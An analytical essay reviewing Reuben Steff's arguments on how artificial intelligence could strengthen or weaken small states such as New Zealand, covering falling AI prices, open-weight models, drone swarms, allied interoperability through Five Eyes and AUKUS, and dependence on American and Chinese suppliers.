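# Reuben Steff on artificial intelligence and the security of small states

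## Who Reuben Steff is and the question he asks about small states

Reuben Steff is a New Zealand scholar of international relations who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the power of states. In much of his work, he asks what happens to a country that cannot build the leading AI systems itself when military and economic strength comes to depend on AI. New Zealand is his main case, but most countries are in the same position, since companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading systems.

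He raised the question in May 2018 in *Emerging Technologies*, a blog post he wrote after a week of research in Washington. He asked how small states could get the newest technologies, whether they could use them well, and in which narrow fields they might try to lead the world. He called the post a "brain dump", but it outlines much of what he argued later, including his worry that only countries willing to take sides between Washington and Beijing might end up with access to advanced technology.

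Scholars have no agreed definition of a small state. Steff's argument fits a relative definition, in which a small state has too few people and too little money to shape the balance of power alone. Many countries meet it. The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore helped to set up in New York in 1992, has 108 members, according to the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA. That is more than half the membership of the United Nations. The members include rich countries with good universities and very poor ones without them, so what is true of New Zealand may not be true of its Pacific neighbours.

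### Career and writings

Steff studied nuclear deterrence before he turned to AI. In *Academic Spotlight*, an interview with the New Zealand security magazine Line of Defence from around the end of 2020, he described nine years of study at the University of Otago, which ended in a doctorate on nuclear deterrence and great-power competition between 1945 and 2014. He then spent two and a half years in New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade before joining the University of Waikato. While at Waikato, he regularly worked on policy for the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the prime minister's department, according to the Lowy Institute's profile *Reuben Steff*. He is now an assistant professor at Mendel University in Brno, in the Czech Republic. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dr Reuben Steff* lists his research themes as US-China competition, AI and the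 global balance of power, nuclear deterrence and missile defence, and the foreign policies of New Zealand, Australia and the United States.

Steff's nuclear training shows in the 2018 blog post, where he compared AI to nuclear weapons 80 years earlier, as a technology that no major state, and perhaps no minor one, could risk missing. The comparison makes the stakes clear enough, but it misleads about who can take part, because making a bomb required an immense military-industrial infrastructure and, as Steff notes in the same post, a state can develop algorithms without one.

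His main writings and interviews on AI and New Zealand's security, in order:

- May 2018: the blog post *Emerging Technologies*, a first sketch of the problem.
- June 2018: an interview, the Asia Media Centre's *Winner of AI race will determine leader of 21st century* (2018), in which he defined AI and was at his most cheerful about New Zealand's chances.
- 2018: Steff and Burton's *Defence, Security and Emergency Response* (2018), a paper with his Waikato colleague Joe Burton for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. It covers what AI could do for the New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF), the police and the emergency services, and what could go wrong.
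- December 2018: a radio interview, RNZ's *Artificial intelligence in the security sphere* (2018), in which he judged New Zealand's military unprepared for the speed of change that AI would demand.
- 2020: the chapter "Artificial Intelligence: Implications for Small States", his most direct treatment of the subject.
- 2023: *Clearer thinking needed as NZ battles compounding crises* (2023), a comment piece for the news site Newsroom. By now he expected generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to transform economies and society.
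- 2024: an article in *The Pacific Review* on New Zealand's "balancing response" to China.
- 2025: the book *New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*, and an article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* making the strategic case for New Zealand to join AUKUS Pillar II, a technology-sharing arrangement among three of its closest partners.
- 2026: *Small force, big data* (2026), a study of defence AI in New Zealand for the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg.

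Steff's outlook for New Zealand becomes more pessimistic between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 he told the Asia Media Centre that he saw no reason why the country could not become a world leader in AI applications. According to the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs (NZIIA) notice for his October 2026 lecture in Wellington, *New Zealand's Strategic (in)Security* (2026), he argues that the country has fewer strategic choices than it thinks and less and less time to make them. The notice also describes an "industrial-age government in an intelligence age", though Steff was already complaining about slow institutions on the radio in 2018.

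### The 2020 volume

The chapter on small states is the third in *Emerging Technologies and International Security*, a collection edited by Steff, Burton and Soare that Routledge published in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date. Simona Soare was then an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies. The editors organized the book by levels, following the American theorist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Man, the State, and War* (1959) sorted explanations of war according to whether they locate the cause in human beings, in the internal make-up of states, or in the system that states form together. The book's levels are the international system, the state, and the relations between the state, society and non-state actors.

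Steff's chapter is in the part on the international system. That part also includes chapters by James Johnson on China's challenge to American leadership in innovation, by Steff and Khusrow Abbasi on AI and the US-China military balance, and by Aiden Warren and Alek Hillas on how to keep autonomous weapons from starting a war by accident. The part on the state covers topics such as Russian information warfare and American drone policy, and the part on society covers topics from deepfakes to 3D-printed guns.

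The chapter's placement in the book suggests that Steff approaches small states as part of a contest in which others are the main players. The chapter could have started with small states' own budgets, universities and procurement offices, which take up much of the 2018 paper with Burton.

Small states may still be able to compete. In a review of the book in *Emerging Technologies and International Security*, Albasar (2023) summarised chapters 2 and 4 as arguing that the AI arms race is multipolar, with several serious competitors. On this view, AI will narrow the gaps among the great powers and between them and the more technologically advanced small and medium states. Albasar found the warning against that hope in chapter 3. Steff co-wrote chapter 4, so he had a part in both arguments.

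Albasar also complained that much of the book's discussion is hypothetical, because the military systems it covers were not yet fully in operation. This is fair for swarms of autonomous weapons but less fair for AI in general. Steff and Burton had noted in 2018 that American forces in Iraq and Syria were already using algorithms, under a programme called Project Maven, to sort through drone footage faster than human analysts could.

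### Realism and the balance of power

Albasar places the book, especially its first part, within realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another. Steff's argument depends mainly on three realist assumptions.

One idea is that no authority stands above states. A country under attack can appeal to the United Nations, but no one is obliged to help, so each government must protect itself. Steff reasons this way about defence policy. In his interview with Line of Defence, he said that New Zealand's forces should respond to "signals from the international system" and that the country might eventually want its own means of deterring larger hostile powers from blackmailing it.

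Realists also measure power by comparison. They focus on the capability gap, the difference between what two states' armed forces and economies can do. A country can improve its forces every year and still fall further behind, so a fast-moving technology worries realists even when every state gains from it. The balance of power applies the same comparison to the whole system. It describes how strength is distributed among the leading states and whether any of them can dominate the rest.

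A state too small to match a threat alone can seek allies. Realists call it balancing when a state builds up its own forces or joins with others against a power it fears. But an ally gains a say in what the state does. An alliance can also make matters worse through the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other side, which then arms in turn.

Steff told Line of Defence that more self-reliance need not conflict with support for multilateral cooperation. He and Burton wanted New Zealand to build enough expertise to speak credibly in international debates on lethal autonomous weapons. He has no patience for the national habit of praising an "independent" foreign policy, because he thinks the phrase "means a different thing to everyone, and therefore means nothing".

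Albasar doubts that the framework still fits. The reviewer argued that the balance of power has lost some of its meaning now that discussion centres on proxy wars, guerrilla warfare and the use of new technology by non-state groups. Steff and Burton cover part of this, since they expected cheaper AI and robotics to reach criminals, terrorists and militant groups. But for New Zealand, the objection seems weak to both me-too realists and their critics, because the country's hardest choices are about China and the United States, and those are balance-of-power choices.

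### New Zealand's position

New Zealand has about five million people. An essay on its defence strategy in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, compares that with China's 1.409 billion, about 280 times as many. No plausible amount of defence spending could make up for the difference, so New Zealand relies on friendly countries.

Australia is New Zealand's only formal military ally. The United States was also an ally under the 1951 ANZUS treaty, but it suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986, after New Zealand refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons. New Zealand stayed in Five Eyes, its intelligence-sharing arrangement with the United States, United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. It has not joined AUKUS, the pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Pillar I of the pact will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines,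 and Pillar II covers advanced technologies such as AI.

New Zealand has stayed out of the pact but still takes part in related work. The public broadcaster RNZ (2026) reported in February that the country had made various arrangements and run experiments with its Five Eyes partners on emerging military technology, which is much of what Pillar II is for. In July, the Otago Daily Times reported in *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026) that New Zealand had joined an American project to speed up the use of AI in combat.

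The practical reason for all this is interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to communicate, share data and fight together. A small force that rarely fights alone is of limited use without it. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *Long-term Insights Briefing summary 2026* (2026) describes keeping pace with technology as critical both for interoperability and for meeting the minimum standards to enter a future theatre of operations. It adds that the benefits have to be weighed against cost, sovereignty, legality and public consent. Steff and Burton warned in 2018 that AI could make it harder for the NZDF to work with other forces, especially if the NZDF adopted the software late.

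But China is New Zealand's largest export market, and Fifield (2026) found in *New Zealand's Two-Track China Policy* that this dependence limits how far Wellington can realign with its Western partners, even as its stance towards Beijing hardens. Steff had described the same dilemma to Line of Defence, saying that New Zealand needed good relations with the United States mainly for security and with China for its economy, and that the more openly it involved itself in their rivalry, the greater the risk that one of them would use its leverage.

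For a long time distance made the bind easier to live with, but Steff thinks that is changing. In *Distance can no longer be NZ's defence strategy* (2026), he pointed to China's military expansion. In his October lecture he added AI and other advanced technologies, which he says are dissolving geographical distance. Software can cross an ocean faster than a fleet can, but an invading force would still have to cross it.

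### What Steff means by AI

Steff told the Asia Media Centre that AI is intelligence demonstrated by machines, and that it lies along a spectrum from "weak" to "strong". Weak AI does a narrow task, such as playing chess or trading on the stock exchange, and may do it better than any person. Strong AI would be as intelligent and creative as human beings, which in 2018 he treated as a theoretical possibility. The systems of 2026 are hard to place on this spectrum, because a single model can write software, analyse images and draft a plan. His argument about small states does not depend on how they are classified, since nearly all the military uses he discusses are narrow.

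His view of AI as an enabler matters more. Steff and Burton called it a "technological enabler" of the NZDF across almost its entire range of platforms and systems, and Albasar found the same premise, that AI is a broad enabler and not itself a weapon, in the first part of the 2020 book. A frigate is a single purchase, whereas AI is used in intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, sensors that alert a crew when a vehicle needs repair, and uncrewed vehicles that carry ammunition or clear explosives. A defence force can therefore add it to equipment it already owns, which suits a small budget. This also makes a shortfall hard to see, because two forces with identical ships and aircraft may differ greatly in what they can do with them.

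Steff and Burton expected the New Zealand Defence Force to need new skills, training, recruitment and organisation as well as the software itself. They noted that commercial firms do most AI development, and that armed forces often have to modify these firms' products heavily before they will work in rough and unpredictable conditions.

Steff argues that AI could both help and harm small states. It may make a country's power depend less on the size of its population, so that a small, skilled state could defend itself with cheap swarms of drones and earn its allies' regard with niche capabilities that larger partners want. But small states that expect AI to be cheap and easy to buy, as Steff himself more or less did in June 2018, may become overly dependent on the major powers, a warning Albasar reports from chapter 3.

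## How AI could strengthen a small state

Most of Steff's hopeful arguments date from 2018. They start from a claim in his May 2018 blog post that some fields of technology have low barriers to entry and that states can acquire new capabilities in them quickly. Software, unlike warships or nuclear weapons, doesn't require a large military industry. Steff thought small states lacked only "political will and awareness of the opportunities".

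In his interview with the Asia Media Centre, Steff also said that New Zealand had to import new technology over vast distances in past industrial revolutions, but would be able to buy AI on the international market almost at once. He added that some of the most innovative American AI companies were teams of only a few people. The companies that train the leading models now employ thousands, but many firms that build applications on top of those models are still that small, and Steff thought New Zealand could lead in applications.

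### Falling prices and open-weight models

Recent evidence supports Steff on price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

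*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of AI performance falls by about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. So a small state that waits a year gets most of the saving, if it can accept being a year behind.

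These are prices for answering test questions. A defence force also pays to connect a model to its own data, secure the model and employ people to check its output, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall 13-fold a year.

Small states can also get near-leading models without the developer's permission. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each open-weight model, he looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177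 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests are probably the better guide for a defence force, since its problems will not be on any public test either. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But a ten-month lag is still short by the standards of defence procurement, where buying a frigate can take a decade.

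Running the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes specialised servers. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it has 3 trillion parameters, which fill three terabytes of memory at one byte each. A state without such servers can rent access to the model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave Moonshot's own price as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But a state that rents from the developer gives up the control that made open weights attractive. When Moonshot launched the previous version in July, it stopped taking new subscribers after three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A state can keep that control by running a smaller model on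 its own hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

All this supports Steff's claim that the barriers to entry are low, leaving aside whether New Zealand's partners would accept a Chinese model on its defence networks. But low barriers don't necessarily narrow the capability gap, because China and the United States pay the same falling prices and can buy far more.

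Cheap AI should help a small state most with jobs that have a natural limit. New Zealand is responsible for about four million square kilometres of ocean and has few ships and aircraft to watch it. If software can examine every satellite image of that area for illegal fishing boats, the job is done. A great power could afford to do it a hundred times over, which would matter very much in a direct contest between two forces but doesn't matter here.

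### Swarms against expensive weapons

Steff thinks swarms could help a small state in direct contests. A swarm is a large number of autonomous machines that coordinate their actions without a human steering each one. Steff and Burton wrote in 2018 that individual soldiers could command fairly cheap fleets of these drones and overwhelm much more expensive military systems. They saw "great asymmetric potential for small states like New Zealand" in this.

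A swarm of drones can overwhelm a warship's defences through numbers. The ship carries a limited stock of missiles for shooting down incoming threats, and each missile may cost far more than the drone it destroys. Even if the crew stops most of the swarm, it can still lose the ship or use up its missiles saving it. Because the drones have no one on board, a commander can also send them farther and on missions too dangerous for soldiers. The drones can divide up the work of sensing, deception and attack, and rearrange themselves when the enemy destroys some of them.

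Steff and Burton hoped this would deter attacks. A small state may be able to make a great power lose more than it gains by attacking, even though the small state can't expect to defeat it.

Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on June 1, 2025 shows how much less an attack can cost than the damage it does. Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, had them driven close to airfields deep inside Russia and launched them at parked aircraft. The service put the damage at about $7 billion. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft, roughly half as many as Ukraine announced, and destroyed about ten. Even at $5,000 each, a high guess for small drones, the 117 would have cost less than $600,000. If the damage was only a quarter of the Ukrainian figure, Russia still lost about 3,000 times what the drones cost, though the drone cost leaves out the trucks and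 more than a year of planning.

The raid is mixed evidence for Steff. It supports the claim about cheap weapons but not the claim that one soldier could command many drones, because President Zelensky said that it used as many operators as drones. Ukraine is also not a small state, and it shares a land border with its enemy. It had about 40 million people before the 2022 invasion, some eight times as many as New Zealand, and foreign governments have since given it aid worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

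Geography may be the most important difference between Ukraine and New Zealand. A hostile force would reach New Zealand by sea or, more likely, put pressure on its trade from thousands of kilometres away, where a drone with a range of a few dozen kilometres is no use. Ukraine's sea drones, which have sunk several Russian warships, are a better model for an island country. But the Black Sea is only about a tenth the size of the ocean area that New Zealand has to watch, and machines that can cross the open Pacific cost much more than quadcopters.

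A small state's rivals can also buy cheap drones and use them as an asymmetric capability against its more advanced technology. Steff and Burton cited Israel, a small state, as already using autonomous vehicles, including self-driving ones that patrolled its border with Gaza. On October 7, 2023, Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras and remote-controlled guns along that border before its fighters crossed.

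Swarms may favour whichever side has less to lose from an exchange of cheap weapons, or perhaps whichever side is defending. They could favour New Zealand if an enemy fleet approached its coast, but not if someone used drones against one of its few frigates.

### Fewer recruits

Small forces also run short of people. Steff and Burton cite a 2014 government defence assessment, which warned that demographic change could make it hard to enlarge the NZDF quickly. They suggest that AI might offset this, because machines could take over simple tasks and work longer than any person, freeing soldiers for work that needs more thought.

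Others made a broader version of the argument at the time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018) observed that middle powers such as Australia and Singapore usually have more capital than labour, so technology that replaces labour suits them. It added that commercial investment can spill over into defence. For instance, a firm might write software that helps a delivery drone avoid obstacles, and an army could adapt it for battlefield surveillance. Such spillovers would help a country with a strong economy and a limited defence budget.

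But AI changes the kind of recruit a force needs, and the new kind may be harder to find. An army that replaces truck drivers with autonomous trucks needs fewer drivers but more engineers, whom private companies also want and can usually pay better. Steff and Burton accepted that the NZDF would have to compete for top international AI talent. New Zealand's own supply of technical graduates is middling. *New Zealand ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), part of a yearly comparison of 139 economies by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, placed the country 61st for the share of its graduates who studied science or engineering.

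### Agility and the aircraft carrier

In the blog post, Steff argued that small states are more agile than their larger partners and can take a new technology from development to use faster. New Zealand could test new equipment in the field, learn how best to operate it and pass the lessons on to its friends.

Steff and Burton supported this by arguing that, historically, the winners of technological revolutions are the states that use a technology best, not those that get it first. Their example, taken from the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, is the aircraft carrier. Britain developed the first carriers in 1918 and intended their aircraft to spot for other warships. The Japanese and American navies were the first to treat carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Steff and Burton saw no reason a small state could not do something similar with swarms.

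Britain had the idea of launching air attacks from carriers as well as the ships to do it, which complicates the example. The Royal Navy bombed German airship sheds from a carrier in July 1918, and in November 1940 its carrier aircraft crippled Italian battleships at Taranto, a year before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The navy fell behind partly because the Royal Air Force controlled naval aircraft for most of the years between the wars and gave them a low priority. This supports Steff's argument, since it shows poor organisation wasting a good invention.

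But the countries that overtook Britain in carriers were large industrial powers. Japan used its carriers very effectively for six months, then could not replace its losses as fast as the United States could build new ships. The carrier example shows that an inventor can lose its lead, but it gives no reason to think a small state will take it. Steff has to rely on his earlier claim that AI, unlike a carrier fleet, is cheap to get into.

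Small states are not always agile, either. Steff and Burton thought that New Zealand's decision makers might distrust analysis by AI, that the NZDF might resist giving combat roles to machines, and that its purchasing might be too slow for software. Some of that caution is sensible, as they said, because AI systems fail in unexpected ways and often can't show how they reached a decision. Raska, in *AI in Defence Strategies of Small States*, also sees opportunities for small countries but stresses that much depends on how their armed forces manage the technology. A small defence ministry has fewer layers of approval than the Pentagon, but it also has fewer people who can judge a new system, and it can afford fewer failed experiments.

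### Filling gaps for allies

Steff's most practical suggestion is a "market survey" of what New Zealand's partners lack. Officials would ask which technologies the United States or Australia wants but is not prioritising, and whether New Zealand could develop one of them. They would also ask what the country is already good at and what it should stop funding. Steff and Burton applied the idea to AI, suggesting that New Zealand could make small, specialised contributions to its allies' intelligence and defence so that it remains "a vital partner".

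This makes sense for a country that depends on its friends and can offer them few ships or troops. But allies may be neglecting a technology because they see little value in it. If it turns out to be important, they can usually afford to build their own version, and New Zealand's contribution is then no longer vital. A niche capability in software may be easier to copy than one that rests on geography or long experience.

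Singapore has a stronger version of the same strategy. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that a small state gains bargaining power by making itself hard to replace in the AI supply chain. Singapore has more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables. Google has committed more than $850 million there and Amazon's cloud business about $9 billion, and the Chinese company Huawei has run an AI laboratory there since 2019. Anyone who puts pressure on Singapore puts this infrastructure and investment at risk. New Zealand would find the position hard to imitate because it doesn't lie on a major route between other countries.

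### Power without population

In the 2018 paper, Steff and Burton argued that AI "could decouple national power from population base and economic size". Until now, a country with more people could raise a larger army and collect more tax to pay for it. If machines do more of the fighting and the work, they argued, power may come to depend on the quality of a state's digital systems, sensors, networks and data, and on its scientists. The benefits would go to small states that are "high tech and high capital". Steff had heard this from more than one expert in Washington.

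The claim is more convincing about population than about economic size. Drones, chips and researchers all cost money, and the "high capital" condition is itself about wealth. A rich country of five million can equip each soldier better than a poor country of a hundred million can, but it can't outspend a country that is both large and fairly rich, as China is becoming.

Steff and Burton doubted that New Zealand met even the condition they set. They noted that it had fallen from 13th in the Global Innovation Index in 2012 to 22nd in 2018. The decline has largely stopped since, with New Zealand ranking between 24th and 27th every year from 2020 to 2025. In *中国位居2026全球创新指数第十*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 金 (2026) gives its 2026 rank as 24th. These movements mean little, because WIPO warns that changes in its data and method affect comparisons between years, and it put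 the margin of error for New Zealand's 2025 rank at 25th to 31st.

Other small states do better than New Zealand. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) ranked Singapore 5th, Israel 14th, Estonia 16th and New Zealand 26th. Estonia, with well under half New Zealand's population, has built AI into its cyber defences and hosts NATO's centre for cyber defence, according to RSIS. Singapore has put more than S$1 billion into a national strategy that aims to triple its AI workforce to 15,000. It has also created a branch of its armed forces, the Digital and Intelligence Service, which uses AI for surveillance, simulation and cyber defence.

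These achievements are mostly budgets, institutions and systems in place. None of them shows a small state holding off a larger one because of AI. RSIS concludes that AI "does not level the playing field", though it does give small states more room to act.

The details of New Zealand's 2025 ranking suggest that it falls short on innovation outputs, especially in technology. It ranked 6th in the world for its institutions, which should help with the agility Steff hopes for, and 22nd for innovation inputs. But it ranked 34th for innovation outputs overall and 41st for knowledge and technology outputs, the category closest to what he and Burton meant by "high tech".

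## How AI could leave a small state weaker and more dependent

In June 2018 Steff expected that countries unable to develop their own AI could easily buy it, but by 2020 he was warning small states not to count on that. The warning is in chapter 3 of the volume he edited with Burton and Soare, and this account of it relies on İlgi Doğa Albasar's 2023 review. According to Albasar, Steff thought small states might fall for the "illusion" that AI would be cheap and readily available on the international market. They could then become too dependent on the major powers, which in the long run might produce a bipolar system, dominated by two great powers.

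Albasar makes the argument in one sentence without explaining the steps. Presumably, a government that expects to buy what it needs has little reason to train its own engineers or build its own computing centres. If the supplier later raises the price or attaches conditions, the government has no domestic alternative. Steff described more specific ways AI could weaken small states in his 2018 and 2023 writings.

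### Did Steff change his mind?

The "illusion" looks a lot like Steff's own remark to the Asia Media Centre in June 2018 that AI would be on sale internationally almost at once. But a month earlier he had worried that only countries willing to take sides would get access. Later that year, Steff and Burton wrote that "key nations" might restrict New Zealand's access to AI software. They wanted the foreign ministry to secure the supply through free trade agreements and careful management of relations with other states. They added that New Zealand might even have to rethink which of its interests are vital, which no country would need to do if AI were freely on sale.

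Steff mostly changed his emphasis. In June 2018, an interviewer asked him whether New Zealand could become a player in the AI market, and his optimistic answer still holds for a start-up that writes applications. But armed forces want things that suppliers have more reason to withhold. Steff does seem to have changed his mind about how far a government can rely on the market. In June 2018 he cited the open market as one reason for optimism, but according to Albasar, chapter 3 presents trusting that market as a mistake.

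Prices have since fallen so fast that cheap AI no longer looks like an illusion. It is much less certain that AI will stay available to everyone.

### Falling out of step with allies

A small force can fall behind its allies if it is slow to adopt AI. New Zealand's army trains to fit its units into larger armies, especially Australia's, according to Arthur (2026) in *New Zealand ground forces drill to dock onto larger armies*. If those armies adopted a command system in which software combines data from every ship, drone and soldier and suggests targets within seconds, a New Zealand unit whose equipment couldn't connect would see neither the data nor the suggested targets. It also couldn't share its own sightings through the system. Allied commanders could pass it messages by voice, which would slow them down, or send it somewhere out of the way.

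Steff extended this argument in *The Strategic Case for New Zealand to Join AUKUS*, an April 2023 article for The Diplomat. He argued that without its partners' technology, the NZDF would become a liability in the field. New Zealand's diplomats and intelligence agencies would lose access to shared intelligence, and its partners might eventually push it out of Five Eyes.

Three years after Steff's account, New Zealand officials made a similar argument about Project Arcadia, the American-led project that the country joined in 2026. Arcadia would create a shared battlefield command system to bring the Five Eyes countries up to the attack speeds of the Iran war, according to the Otago Daily Times. News Wire's *NZ warned it would be cut off from Five Eyes without Arcadia* (2026) summarised April briefings, obtained by RNZ, in which defence officials warned that New Zealand would be outside future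 Five Eyes information sharing if it didn't help to build the system. The officials were making the case for joining, so they had a reason to stress the consequences of staying out.

New Zealand is a late adopter so far. In reply to an official information request, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said it was not using AI operationally and was only trying it out for research. A year later it had approved only one AI tool for all staff, Copilot Chat, an assistant in Microsoft's office software (New Zealand Defence Force, 2026), though some units may have permission to use others. But three months before that, an American system called Maven had helped military planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes this use of Maven.

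A state that buys a model for its own use can sensibly wait a year for the price to fall, but it can't wait with a shared command system, because its larger partners decide when to switch. New Zealand has planned a six-year build for its part in Arcadia, according to iTnews' *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia*. AI changes quickly, so the partners will probably have changed the system a good deal before New Zealand finishes.

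### Companies that choose their customers

Armed forces once bought most of their important technology from firms that depended on military orders, but AI companies don't depend on them. Steff and Burton pointed out in 2018 that these companies can often earn more on the open market than by selling only to armed forces, and that some object morally to military uses. Google had just pulled out of Project Maven, an earlier stage of the American programme, and pledged not to make AI for weapons.

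The Pentagon could find other suppliers, but a small state is a minor customer and has much less influence over any supplier. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) recalls Ukraine's 2022 sea drone attack on Russian ships in Crimea. The drones lost their connection on the way and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service in the area. Sea drones are among the more promising cheap weapons for an island country, but they have to communicate across long stretches of open water.

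A company can also restrict access for reasons unrelated to the customer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This may be a good safety measure, but a company that pauses general release can still supply chosen customers, and a small state may not be among them.

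New Zealand could probably afford the AI for a short military campaign. Späth reports that the American forces' use of AI in the Iran campaign peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens a day. That many tokens would cost between $40,000 and $200,000 at the list prices of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model, and about twice as much with Claude Opus 5.5. A secure military service would cost more, but New Zealand could afford even several times these sums. It would have more trouble finding a company willing to sell the service for that purpose and to keep it running if the war became unpopular.

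### Governments that can withhold technology

The companies also answer to the governments of the countries where they are based. The American firm Planet Labs said it would withhold satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely at the White House's request, with case-by-case exceptions. One of the most attractive uses of AI for New Zealand is searching satellite images of its huge ocean area, which it could not do if the images stopped coming.

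Gupta's main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted to restrict the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, and OpenAI stepped in within hours. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction from a court in California, although an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in a parallel case. Gupta argues that a foreign military customer would have had no such legal protection. The case also shows that a company can keep its promises to a small state only as far as its own government allows.

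Gupta also worries about a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a service or makes it less accurate while denying that anything has changed. Her example, a 200-millisecond delay that ruins a strike, isn't very convincing, because forces try not to rely on a distant data centre for split-second decisions. Späth notes that advanced Ukrainian drones carry their own computing so they can keep working when the enemy jams their signals. A gradual loss of accuracy in intelligence analysis seems more plausible. A customer could check for this by giving the model the same test questions every week, but would need people who know how to write good ones.

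Small states have long depended on foreign weapons. Steff noted in 2023 that most of New Zealand's arms since 2010 had come from the United States. When India bought Rafale fighters, France kept the source code for the aircraft's radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. But a supplier can switch off a cloud service on the day of a quarrel, whereas an aircraft can keep flying at least until the spare parts run out.

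Friendly governments can also obtain a customer's data. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can require American companies to hand over data they store anywhere in the world. This includes Microsoft, so the New Zealand Defence Force's choice of Copilot Chat matters even if staff use it only for office work. For New Zealand, which already shares intelligence with the United States, this is probably a smaller worry than losing the service.

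Enemies can attack the infrastructure as well. During the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as legitimate military targets. A small state that rents computing from these companies can lose it because of a war it has no part in.

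The strikes also weaken the case for copying Singapore, which hopes that foreign data centres on its soil will discourage others from pressuring it. Hosting them may deter a country that uses the data centres or trades with their owners, but Iran had little to lose from its strikes.

### Choosing a technological sphere

Steff's 2023 argument about lock-in starts from 5G mobile networks. Washington persuaded and pressed its allies to reject Chinese 5G equipment. It then joined Japan and the Netherlands in cutting off China's supply of the most advanced chips. The 5G dispute reached New Zealand early, in November 2018, when its signals intelligence agency turned down a plan by the telecoms company Spark to use Huawei's equipment.

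Steff expected the same to happen with other technologies. Once a country has built its systems around American or Chinese products, the supplier controls the upgrades, and it is easiest for the country to buy the next generation from the same supplier. Washington and Beijing can then reward or punish the customer by speeding up or holding back new technology. As more countries commit to one supplier or the other, the world divides into two technological spheres. This would explain how dependence could lead to the bipolar system in Albasar's summary, though Steff published the 5G argument three years after the chapter.

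The comparison with 5G is only partly right. A mobile network has thousands of masts and other parts that are expensive to replace, whereas a software team can sometimes change the AI model behind an application in a few days. Lock-in is more likely to come from everything around the model, such as data formats, security clearances, staff training and weapons.

New Zealand's next big drone purchase is a good example. The NZDF wants long-range attack drones in service by October 2027 and has up to NZ$300 million to spend, according to News Wire's *New Zealand Defence Force plans to have kamikaze drones in service* (2026), based on an RNZ report. Three people or fewer should be able to fire them from a hidden truck. This is close to the cheap, lightly crewed weapon that Steff and Burton hoped for in 2018. But under the plans, the drones would also be linked to an American command system. New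 Zealand could replace the drones fairly easily, but leaving the command system would be much harder.

American pressure may also limit which models New Zealand can use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years. The recommendation doesn't bind New Zealand, but if Congress adopted it, the US government would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese model on a network connected to Arcadia.

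For now, New Zealand would lose little performance by giving up Chinese models, since the best American open-weight model is only about 12 weeks behind the best Chinese one. The loss would be much greater if American companies stopped publishing their models, because New Zealand would then have to rent models from them or break with its partners' rules.

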